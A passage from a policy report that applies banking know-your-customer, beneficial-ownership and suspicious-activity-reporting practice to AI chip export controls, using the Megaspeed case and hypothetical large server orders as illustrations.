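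American banks can also rely on another financial institution that deals with the same customer, under stricter conditions. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator and a legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must also sign a contract promising to certify every year that it has implemented its programme and will carry out the agreed checks. Under an older edition of the examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering InfoBase*, the contract and certificate were normally enough to satisfy an examiner, unless the examiner had reason to think the reliance unreasonable, for example because the authorities had already taken action against the other institution over its controls.

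FATF's version puts the risk more firmly on the relying bank. The bank must obtain the identifying information immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other firm has a supervisor and follows the rules on customer checks. Even then, the relying bank keeps final responsibility.

In chip distribution, the reseller is often the only firm that has dealt with the end customer, so relying on its checks is practical. But a server maker today generally faces no penalty if it didn't know what its reseller had missed. Under a rule like FATF's, it would be responsible for the reseller's failure, which would give it a reason to choose careful resellers and read their files.

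No agency routinely examines how chip resellers vet their buyers, so a reseller in Malaysia could not meet the American conditions for reliance. At most, it could act like the car dealer, with the server maker responsible for the reseller's checks. Governments could let server makers rely on resellers more fully only after someone started inspecting the resellers.

### Similar schemes for computing

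Several proposals and rules have applied bank-style checks to AI chips or their rental. In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted cloud companies to identify the customers who used the most computing power and report high-risk ones to the US government. At the time, cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

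Egan and Heim opposed a total ban on Chinese customers, partly because it might drive them to suppliers outside American influence. They also pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

Their scheme would have applied only to customers whose total paid-for calculations passed a threshold. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which they thought had cost about $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out a customer's total without looking at its data, and could set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

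The list of information to collect, which came largely from banking, included proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and the purpose of the computing. If the customer planned to rent the computing to others, the provider might investigate those renters too. Signs of high risk included unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than the leading models needed.

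Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because so few customers would reach the threshold. For comparison, they cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a threshold fixed at its level would cover far more companies. Egan and Heim foresaw this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They also expected customers to split large projects between providers to stay below it, as money launderers split cash deposits. They therefore suggested that providers share information, although competition law might have prevented this.

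The scheme could have built on a 2021 order by President Trump that told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts. The order was about cyberattacks, and Egan and Heim suggested adding stricter checks for the largest AI customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have done part of this. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, certify their procedures every year and report certain foreign customers training large AI models. The companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, much as a correspondent bank must assess its respondents.

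The proposal was not final when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked one of the two orders behind it, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but the 2021 order remained in force. Since then, Washington has focused on controlling remote access through export law. Morrison Foerster reports that in January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would expressly extend export controls to remote access. The November 2026 rule partly achieved the same goal by making some chip sales depend on who will rent the chips.

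### The vetting conditions for H200 sales to China

The closest that US chip rules have come to correspondent banking is the January 2026 rule on selling the H200 and similar chips to China. An exporter that wants BIS to consider such a sale case by case has to vet its buyer and find out how the buyer vets others. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats these conditions as part of a year-long trend towards heavier customer checks. The exporter must:

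- confirm that the chips are not for military, weapons or military-intelligence use, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access
- obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS
- list the intended cloud users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there
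- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that it won't pass AI models trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees
- describe the buyer's physical security

Much of this resembles the rules for payable-through accounts, since the exporter has to know about customers it does not serve directly. The export rule is weaker on verification, because an exporter can verify a cloud company's promises "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means asking the buyer. The list of intended users may also be out of date within weeks, as the cloud company's customers change.

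The rule is much stricter about the chips than about their buyers. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, but no independent body has to test the buyer's customer checks. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the application by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it expected the change to bring only 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is hardly enough time to describe a cloud company's vetting procedures, let alone check them.

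It is hard to judge how well these conditions work. Mayer Brown noted reports in January that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. The conditions also apply only to exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau, so they would not cover a sale to a Malaysian company.

### An order for 1,000 servers

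Suppose a Malaysian company founded six months ago orders 8,000 Nvidia B200 chips, in 1,000 servers of eight, through a local reseller for a new data centre. By Nvidia's specifications, each server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so the order needs roughly 14 megawatts before cooling, well above the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. Renting just 42 of the servers to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

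A bank would rate such a customer as high risk. The company is new, the order is enormous, and the firm that knows the customer best earns money from the sale. Unless the company is American-owned, the order needs a licence, but BIS would still depend heavily on what the seller had found out. A file built to banking standards might look like this:

| Part of the file | What the buyer provides | What the seller checks independently |
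|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered name and number, office address, directors | An extract taken directly from the company registry, and a visit to the office |
| Ownership | Owners and ultimate parent | Registry records in each country in the chain |
| Purpose | Business plan and list of expected cloud customers | Direct contact with the largest of those customers |
| Premises | Lease and electricity contract | Confirmation from the landlord and the power company that there is room and supply for 14 megawatts |
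| Money | Source of funds | A reference from the buyer's bank, and a check that the payer is the buyer |
| Reseller | Its own file on the buyer | The reseller's record, procedures and a sample of its other files |
| Decision | Answers to any follow-up questions | Written risk rating and approval by a senior manager outside sales |

The seller would also record how it resolved any discrepancy, as banks must. If the buyer said it had 20 megawatts of power and the electricity company knew of only two, the seller would have to explain the difference in the customer's file.

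Now suppose the reseller never contacts the landlord, the lease is false, and the servers go to China. Today the server maker would generally be liable only under the knowledge standard. Under FATF's approach to reliance, the server maker would be responsible for the missing check, whatever it knew. It could try to recover its losses from the reseller under their contract. Nvidia, as the server maker's supplier, would be in the position of a correspondent bank, responsible for having properly assessed the server maker's controls.

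The result would be different if the server maker had contacted the landlord, made the other checks and still been deceived. Bank rules require a reasonable belief about who the customer is, so a bank that checks competently has not broken the identification rule if a criminal fools it. Under a similar rule, a seller would be responsible more for the quality of its checks, which it can control, than for what the buyer eventually did. Export law has no equivalent today, so Congress or BIS would have to create that duty.

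### Forged papers

The main objection to this kind of vetting is that smugglers can forge almost any document a seller asks for, and the forgeries can pass the check. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors in one American case say the defendants used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy AI chips and wrote fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Asking the buyer more questions might only have led to more forged documents.

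In 2003, the US Treasury and bank regulators encouraged banks, but did not require them, to check independent sources even when a customer had shown identity documents, because those documents may be fraudulent or illegally obtained. For large chip orders, a rule could require such checks at little cost, since there are few buyers and each order is worth so much. Morgan Lewis likewise advises data centres that a signed end-use certificate may not be enough to overcome a red flag, and that they should look for more reliable evidence.

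The chip cases mostly support the regulators' answer. The order for 750 servers collapsed after the chipmaker couldn't confirm the Thai end user. In the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, a call to the landlord might have exposed the allegedly false claims about leased space, if the seller had found the phone number itself and the caller didn't stand to gain from the sale.

Independent checks work best at catching false statements, but a shell company may not need to make many. A registry clerk could have confirmed that the Malaysian shell company existed, and a landlord could have confirmed that it had rented space, without either knowing who was behind the order.

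## Finding out who owns and controls the customer

A seller needed to know who owned or controlled the Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s in order to expose it. Banks have had to find this out about corporate customers for years, and many governments record it in registers. Export law also has ownership and control tests, but they differ from the banks' and can give a different result for the same company.

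### Owners and controllers

A beneficial owner is an individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies. Most rules define the term with two tests. The ownership test covers anyone who holds more than a set share of the company, usually 25 percent. The control test covers people who can direct the company without holding that much, for example because they can appoint most of its directors.

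FATF tells banks to look first for people with a controlling stake. If a bank finds none, or doubts that the people it found are really in charge, it should look for anyone with control by other means. If that fails too, it should record the company's senior manager. The American rule for banks, which took effect in 2018, requires them to collect the names of everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company's equity and of one person with significant responsibility for running it.

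Owners can easily stay below the 25 percent threshold. If five cousins each own 20 percent of a company, an American bank has to record only the manager, even though one family owns the whole company. FATF treats 25 percent as the highest acceptable threshold, and a European Union regulation that applies from July 2027 allows a threshold as low as 15 percent for riskier kinds of company.

FATF's last step, accepting a manager's name when no owner can be found, would work badly for chip sales. Every front company can name a director, so the seller would learn nothing about the companies it most needs to understand.

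### Ownership registers

In most registers, the company itself reports its beneficial owners to a government office. False reports are usually an offence, but until recently few of these offices did much to check what companies told them.

The United States now exempts nearly all companies from its register of company owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 because American states had let people form companies without disclosing who owned them. Reporting to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network began in January 2024, and officials expected more than 30 million companies to file. In March 2025 the agency exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they don't have to report owners who are Americans.

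This matters for chips because some of the alleged smuggling companies are American. ALX Solutions in California and Janford Realtor in Florida would both be exempt. Even without the exemption, a chip seller could not have looked them up, because the law opened the register only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The register would have helped BIS investigators more than chip sellers.

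A 2018 directive gave the public access to European registers of company owners, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public within days. Under a 2024 directive, people with a "legitimate interest" still have access, including journalists, campaign groups, and anyone who is about to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into their own law. A chip seller might qualify as a prospective business partner, though a registrar could object that American export controls are not money-laundering law.

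Britain's register has been free for anyone to search since 2016. In November 2025 the British registrar, Companies House, began requiring new directors and owners to verify their identity, and gave existing ones a year to comply. A smuggler can no longer easily invent a British director. But the check only confirms that people are who they claim to be, so someone who passes it can still claim to own a company that belongs to someone else.

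The registers that matter most for AI chips are in Southeast Asia. Since 2020, Singaporean companies have had to report anyone who controls more than 25 percent of the company to a central register that only public agencies can read. Since June 2025, the public has been able to see whether a director or shareholder is a nominee acting for someone else, but the name of the person they act for is confidential.

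### How reliable the records are

In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 people listed as younger than two on the British register of company owners, including one who had not been born yet. Many of these entries were probably typing errors, but the registrar accepted them, so it would presumably also accept a false owner.

Trusts cause a harder problem. Britain has a separate register for overseas companies that own British land. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Advani and colleagues found that for about 70 percent of the properties covered, information about the real owner was missing or not public. This was often because the ownership chain included a trust, and many of those owners had broken no rule.

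The best evidence on how people get anonymous companies comes from an experiment that the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman described in their 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*. They tested company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these agents should identify the real owner, but some countries, including the United States, had not put this into law at the time.

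The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Each email asked for help setting up a company and said the client wanted confidentiality. The researchers varied the rest at random. Some clients came from rich countries with little corruption, while others looked like corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists. Some emails mentioned the international standards or the penalties for ignoring them, and some offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

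Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification (certified copies of documents), and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling agents about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering a premium made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

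The email exchanges stopped before any company was formed, so some of these agents may have asked for documents later. Many others never replied, which could mean that they were quietly refusing or that a spam filter caught the email. The results are also more than a decade old, and both havens and rich countries have tightened their rules since. *Banking Bad?*, a later experiment by the same three researchers, used real shell companies to approach banks as well as formation agents, and found little sign that either was more cautious with riskier-looking customers.

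The finding about premiums is the most worrying one for chips. The profit on a few smuggled servers would easily cover the premium, and the smuggler needs only one agent to accept it. A seller should therefore not rely on a company's registration to show who owns it, and should investigate ownership itself.

### The tests in export law

Ownership matters in export law because a foreign organisation on the Entity List could buy through a subsidiary with another name, and a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in another country. BIS has written a separate test for each problem.

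Under the affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, a foreign company is subject to the same restrictions as its listed owners if their combined stake, direct or indirect, is at least 50 percent. The Treasury had long used a similar test for financial sanctions. Before the rule, a subsidiary that wasn't itself on the Entity List was generally free to buy, although a listed parent was a red flag.

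The rule also required a seller that knew its buyer had a listed owner to find out how large the stake was. If the seller couldn't find out, it needed a licence before shipping. Smaller stakes still counted as a red flag.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the government suspended it that November for a year, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's subsidiary can again avoid the restrictions unless BIS has listed the subsidiary by name.

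For AI chips, the ultimate-parent test closes much of this gap, because a buyer whose parent is headquartered in China needs a licence whether or not BIS has listed the parent. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule uses the same test to count a data centre's Chinese customers and to exempt American-owned buyers. The test BIS wrote in October 2023 did not set a percentage for deciding which company is the parent. That makes it harder to evade by cutting a stake to 49 percent, but leaves a seller unsure how to treat a joint venture with two equal owners.

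BIS issued guidance on the ultimate-parent test on 31 May 2026, and there is a dispute over whether a gap in the rules had existed until then. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence for chip sales to almost every country and so made a separate test for Chinese parents largely unnecessary. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. One could argue either that the older test still applied or that nobody had properly reinstated it. The dispute matters to sellers mostly because some past sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries were lawful if there was a gap, but may have been violations if there wasn't.

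Neither test reaches every Chinese-owned buyer. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one company that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent, and another that is among Nvidia's "preferred partners". A sale from one Californian company to another is generally not an export, so it needs no licence unless the seller knows the chips are going abroad unlawfully.

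### Three layers of half-ownership

Similar ownership percentages can produce opposite answers, depending on how a rule adds them up. Suppose a company on the Entity List owns 50 percent of company A, A owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of the customer, C.

One method is to multiply the stakes. The listed company's share of C is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, which is below a 25 percent threshold. So even if one person owned the whole listed company, a bank that used only this method would not record that person as an owner of C.

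The affiliates rule works down the ownership chain one company at a time. If a listed company owns half of A, the restrictions apply to A. If A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, they apply to B and C too. The listed company has only a small claim on C's profits, but it may have a decisive say at every level.

| Stakes, from the top down | Share after multiplying | Above 25 percent? | Does the 50 percent rule apply to C? |
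|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 51%, 51%, 51% | 13.3% | No | Yes |
| 49%, 100%, 100% | 49% | Yes | No |
| 100%, 100%, 24% | 24% | No | No |
| Two listed companies with 30% each of A, then 100%, 100% | 30% each | Yes | Yes, because the stakes add up to 60% |

The third row shows the weakness of the cascading test. If a listed company owns half of a subsidiary, or slightly more, and sells a 2 percent stake, the test no longer covers the subsidiary or the companies beneath it. The listed company still keeps nearly half the profits and probably most of its influence. A 25 percent threshold would still reveal that owner. A seller could sensibly use the 25 percent test to decide which owners the buyer must disclose and the cascading test to decide which sales to stop. Neither test catches the case in the fourth row, where only a test of actual control would help.

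### Who owns Megaspeed

The ownership of Megaspeed International, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia had trouble finding, has been in doubt for almost as long as the company has been buying chips. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), made it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

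Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was the Singaporean arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company, Huang Le Ltd, five months after the first American chip controls. Alice Huang, a businesswoman whose Chinese name is Huang Le, controlled that company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed listed her as managing director for eight months and then removed her from its paperwork, although she has also described herself as chief executive. The director at the time of the article was a Singaporean based in Shanghai.

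More recently, Megaspeed's sole shareholder has been another Singaporean company, Swiftdata. An interior design firm has occupied the unit at Swiftdata's registered address for four years, according to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026), which relays a report in The Straits Times. Many honest companies register at an address where they don't work, but Swiftdata owned a company with billions of dollars of hardware, and a visit was enough to show that something was odd.

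A bank that accepted the 2023 sale at face value would have identified Alice Huang as the owner, because she met the 25 percent test through her company in the British Virgin Islands. The ultimate-parent test depends on where companies are headquartered, so a Chinese citizen can own a company that counts as Singaporean. If Huang really owned Megaspeed and it was run from Singapore, selling it chips for use in Malaysia or Indonesia generally needed no licence. If 7Road or another Chinese company secretly kept control, sellers probably needed a licence for the restricted chips from October 2023 on. The legality of many chip sales to Megaspeed may therefore depend on whether the 2023 sale was genuine, even if every chip stayed where it was supposed to.

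The timing looks suspicious but is hard to interpret. In early 2023 the controls depended mainly on where the chips were delivered, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy them for use outside China. Cutting the tie to 7Road became much more valuable that October, when BIS introduced the ultimate-parent test. The sellers may have anticipated the change, or may have thought an independent company would find it easier to get chips.

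Researchers have found connections between Megaspeed and China, but they have not shown that a Chinese company owns it now. C4ADS concluded in September 2026 that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Two months later, Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace the company to "historical Chinese state investment". A past investment is a good reason for a seller to ask more questions, but it doesn't establish who controls the company today.

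### The investigations, and the replies

According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. In October 2025 a letter from Senator Cotton's office asked Commerce to look into Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership", among other things.

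Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped investigating Megaspeed. The joint statement, released eight days later, instead says the Justice Department took the lead on a criminal case after the June visit. It refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announces no charges against Megaspeed.

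Nvidia's "no sell" list evidently didn't stop its chips from reaching Megaspeed. In November 2025, after the ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg and summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. A server maker may have been filling an earlier order, or Megaspeed may have found another supplier.

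Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given American officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Part of the problem with the missing chips may therefore have been that Nvidia did not know what its own partners had sold, which would be a record-keeping failure and not evidence that any chips went to China. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

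Nvidia says the ban still stands and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed only parts and replacements. But in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Both statements could be true if the ban was Nvidia's own decision. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed remained an official Nvidia cloud partner, which is still strange. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent press reports had raised further questions. Nvidia's board is also investigating, after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang. American officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. He says he did not believe this and never gave her confidential information.

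Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Singapore says she played down her role. Singapore's authorities investigated her as chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder (박, 2026, *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…우린 합법 사업 하고 있어*, on the Korean news site iNews24). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, the press claims lack verifiable evidence, and it has hired outside lawyers and will investigate internally. Its statement about Huang's role does not establish who owns Swiftdata.

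On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The American and Singaporean investigations were continuing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). The United States cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion but, as *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes, did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Officials will presume against approving any licence to supply the seven companies.

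BIS listed Megaspeed, Swiftdata, and companies in Malaysia and Thailand. It had to name each one because the affiliates rule is suspended. Megaspeed also has affiliates in the United States and Australia, which are not among the seven listed companies. If the rule returns in January, it will cover any foreign company that is at least half owned by the seven. It would still not cover a sister company owned directly by the same person, because the rule only extends to companies owned by a listed party, and BIS has not listed that person.

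### What a list of shareholders leaves out

The filings for Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates name a single officer, aged 29, and give a shop in a small Australian town as his home address, according to Reuters reporting relayed by EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026). He may live above the shop or have used it to receive post. A bank would want to know whether he made the decisions or was a nominee for someone else. Nominees are legal in many countries, and the agreement that reveals the real owner is usually a private contract, so a bank that checked only the nominee's passport would find nothing wrong.

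Someone can also control a company without owning any of its shares. Chinese law limits foreign ownership, so many Chinese internet companies have raised money abroad through a variable interest entity, a structure in which a foreign-listed company controls a Chinese business through contracts. Someone could use similar contracts to control a data-centre company in Malaysia while its share register accurately showed a Malaysian owner with 100 percent of the shares.

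The biggest gap for AI chips is probably in checking who funds the purchase, because the hardware can cost far more than the company buying it is worth. Suppose a Singaporean entrepreneur puts $10 million into a new cloud company, a Chinese client prepays $390 million for several years of computing, and the company spends the $400 million on servers. The entrepreneur owns every share but supplied only 2.5 percent of the money, and the client could ruin the company by demanding a refund. An ownership test would not identify the client, and a control test might do so only if the seller had seen the contract.

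Megaspeed's accounts gave sellers an early reason to ask who was funding it. iNews24 reported that its assets grew about 90-fold in roughly a year, to $3 billion, which implies that they started at around $33 million. Ordinary lenders do finance AI data centres on this scale, and fast growth was common in the industry. But a seller would still have learned more about Megaspeed by finding out who provided the nearly $3 billion than by reading its share register.

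Ownership can also change after delivery. A Chinese group that cannot buy the servers could try to buy the company that has them. A seller could use the contract to require the customer to report any new owner with a stake above 25 percent, any change in who appoints the directors, and any loan secured on the servers. If the customer failed to report, the seller could refuse further orders and withhold technical support. That is weaker than a bank's power to freeze an account, but it would probably still matter to companies that run thousands of these chips, because they need spare parts.

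For large orders, a chip seller would need an ownership chart that ends in named people, along with the contracts and loans that paid for the servers. Collecting all this would be expensive for a bank with millions of customers, but large chip orders are few and valuable enough to justify it. Honest buyers may object to showing a supplier their financing, especially if the supplier also invests in their competitors. An outside law firm or auditor could read the documents instead and certify who owns and controls the buyer.

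Some buyers will still have owners that nobody can identify. The most useful model for these cases is the suspended affiliates rule, which required a licence when a seller knew of a listed owner but couldn't establish the size of its stake. BIS could likewise require a licence for any large order where the seller can't establish who controls the buyer. A front company would then no longer benefit from withholding its owner's name, though it could still give a convincing false one.

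## Monitoring orders and reporting suspicious ones

Most checks on identity and ownership happen before the first sale. A customer can pass them honestly and start behaving oddly a year later, or pass them with forged papers and then place orders that raise suspicion. Banks therefore also have to monitor their customers' transactions and report any that look illicit. Chip sellers have no general duty to report suspicions, and a seller that turns down a suspicious order doesn't have to tell anyone.

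### From alert to investigation

A bank's monitoring usually starts with software that compares transactions with set rules and the customer's past behaviour. Repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 would trigger an alert, because banks must report larger ones automatically. An analyst then checks the alert against the customer's file and closes it if there is an ordinary explanation. If there isn't, a more senior investigator decides whether the bank should report the activity.

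Analysts close most alerts without filing a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves criminal money, has no apparent lawful purpose or uses the bank to help commit a crime. These crimes include evading export controls, according to *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a notice to banks from BIS and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The duty also covers attempted transactions, so a bank that refuses a payment may still have to report it. Suspicion is a much lower standard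 than the "high probability" that makes a chip seller liable.

The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request.

A bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a SAR. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of recent official guidance, it can still ask about the transaction, and it can say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, even if the customer then guesses that it filed a report. Chip sellers would need the same freedom, since they have to question buyers about red flags. Federal law also protects banks and their staff from customer lawsuits over a report.

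### How many reports investigators use

Banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and others filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These reports go into a database that also holds routine reports, such as the 21.5 million that firms filed that year on large cash transactions. Officials searched the database 63.9 million times, mostly through federal agencies' own linked systems.

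It is hard to tell from these numbers how many SARs were useful. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, say that 11.7 percent of the cases they opened that year began with a report in the database. About nine-tenths of those reports were SARs, so SARs started roughly one case in ten. The agency also says that 88.6 percent of its new cases had at least one report on the main subject, but that figure includes cases where the only report was a routine one about a lawful cash deposit.

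Going by the FBI's figures, subjects of its investigations in five programmes, including financial crime, terrorism and drugs, appeared in roughly 20,000 of the year's SARs, or 0.4 percent. The useful share is probably higher, because this count leaves out other agencies' cases and reports that will matter only later. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of their SARs. That figure may also be too low, because banks want lighter reporting rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

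Users of the database are much more positive. In a survey of about 1,400 of them, 86 percent said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low, and people who find a database useful are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Investigators value being able to search the reports, but most SARs probably never contribute to a case.

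### Why banks report too much

A bank that misses a launderer can face a very large fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. Reporting a harmless customer takes only some staff time, so banks file a report when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines for missed reports affect what banks report. Moderate fines make banks look harder for suspicious transactions. If the fines are too high, banks also report transactions they consider only slightly suspicious. In the extreme case, a bank reports every transaction, and investigators can't tell which ones it found suspicious. Takáts suggested lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

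American regulators tried a milder remedy in October 2025, when they told banks that they don't have to document each decision not to file a report. This removes one reason to file, but banks still fear being fined if they don't.

BIS would be less able than FinCEN to cope with a large number of defensive reports. Grunewald and Fist describe BIS's technology as antiquated and note that it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. If chip sellers had to report suspicious orders, they should probably face penalties for having no working system or ignoring an obvious sign, but not for every misjudgement.

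### Sharing suspicions

A launderer rejected by one bank can try another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks voluntarily share what they know about a customer to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Before sharing, a bank must register with FinCEN and check that the other bank has registered too. The law protects both banks from liability if they follow the rules.

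According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), more than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, and 65,480 SARs mentioned information shared in this way, up from 48,223 the year before. Those 65,480 were only about 1.4 percent of all SARs.

Chip sellers have no comparable scheme. If Dell turns down a buyer, Supermicro may never hear about it. Nvidia supplies both and could warn them, but it would have to know what its partners were doing, and it undercounted their sales to Megaspeed by 50,000 chips. Competitors that agree not to serve a customer could also violate antitrust law. Congress could solve that with an exemption for sharing signs of diversion, but not prices or sales plans.

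The government can also ask banks about specific suspects. Under section 314(a), investigators send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and FinCEN asks banks whether they have accounts or transactions in those names. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject.

This would be easy to copy for chips because they have so few large sellers. BIS could send every server maker and major distributor the same confidential list of names and ask each company whether it had supplied anyone on the list or received an order from them. In Megaspeed's case, officials could then have compared each supplier's answer with Nvidia's total.

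### The codes for export evasion

Banks already report some suspected export violations. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS asked them to put the code FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in any suspicious activity report (SAR) about goods that might be going to Russia in breach of export controls, so that officials could find these reports among the millions of others. In November 2023 the agencies added a second code, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for suspected evasion involving other countries. In the notice introducing it, they told banks to look closely at goods descriptions that mention AI chips or graphics processing units.

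The notice also lists warning signs in payments and paperwork. A customer might pay far more than the market price, or buy something that doesn't fit its business. A payment due from a country of concern might switch to another country at the last minute. The delivery address might belong to a mail centre or a logistics company. FinCEN and BIS caution that no single sign proves wrongdoing.

The Russian code produced 333 reports in just over a year, covering nearly $1 billion of transactions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Shares Export Control Evasion Trends Identified by Banks, Investigating Leads*. Fewer than one SAR in 10,000 carried the code. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, said the agency had used some of the reports to open investigations and add names to the Entity List. His statement doesn't show how many of the leads were good, but a small agency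 could read all 333 reports.

There is less evidence about the global code, the one that matters for chips going to China. Abdelhady (2024) pointed out in *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* that FinCEN's public statistics have no obvious category for export cases.

Banks also have a limited view of the goods, because an ordinary payment message may not show what the customer bought. In its October 2024 guidance to banks, BIS accepts that they usually can't assess every transaction before it goes through, and it concentrates on having them review transactions afterwards. A bank that finances the shipment knows more, because it may have the contract and the end-use certificate. According to Abdelhady, BIS may also respond to a SAR by giving the bank information that establishes a violation. The bank would then break export law if it knowingly went on financing the deal.

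Banks can often see where a buyer's money came from when the seller can't. The shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s had a bank that could have seen who sent the money. But a Malaysian bank reports to Malaysian authorities, so American officials would have to ask those authorities for the information or rely on a report from an American bank that cleared the dollars.
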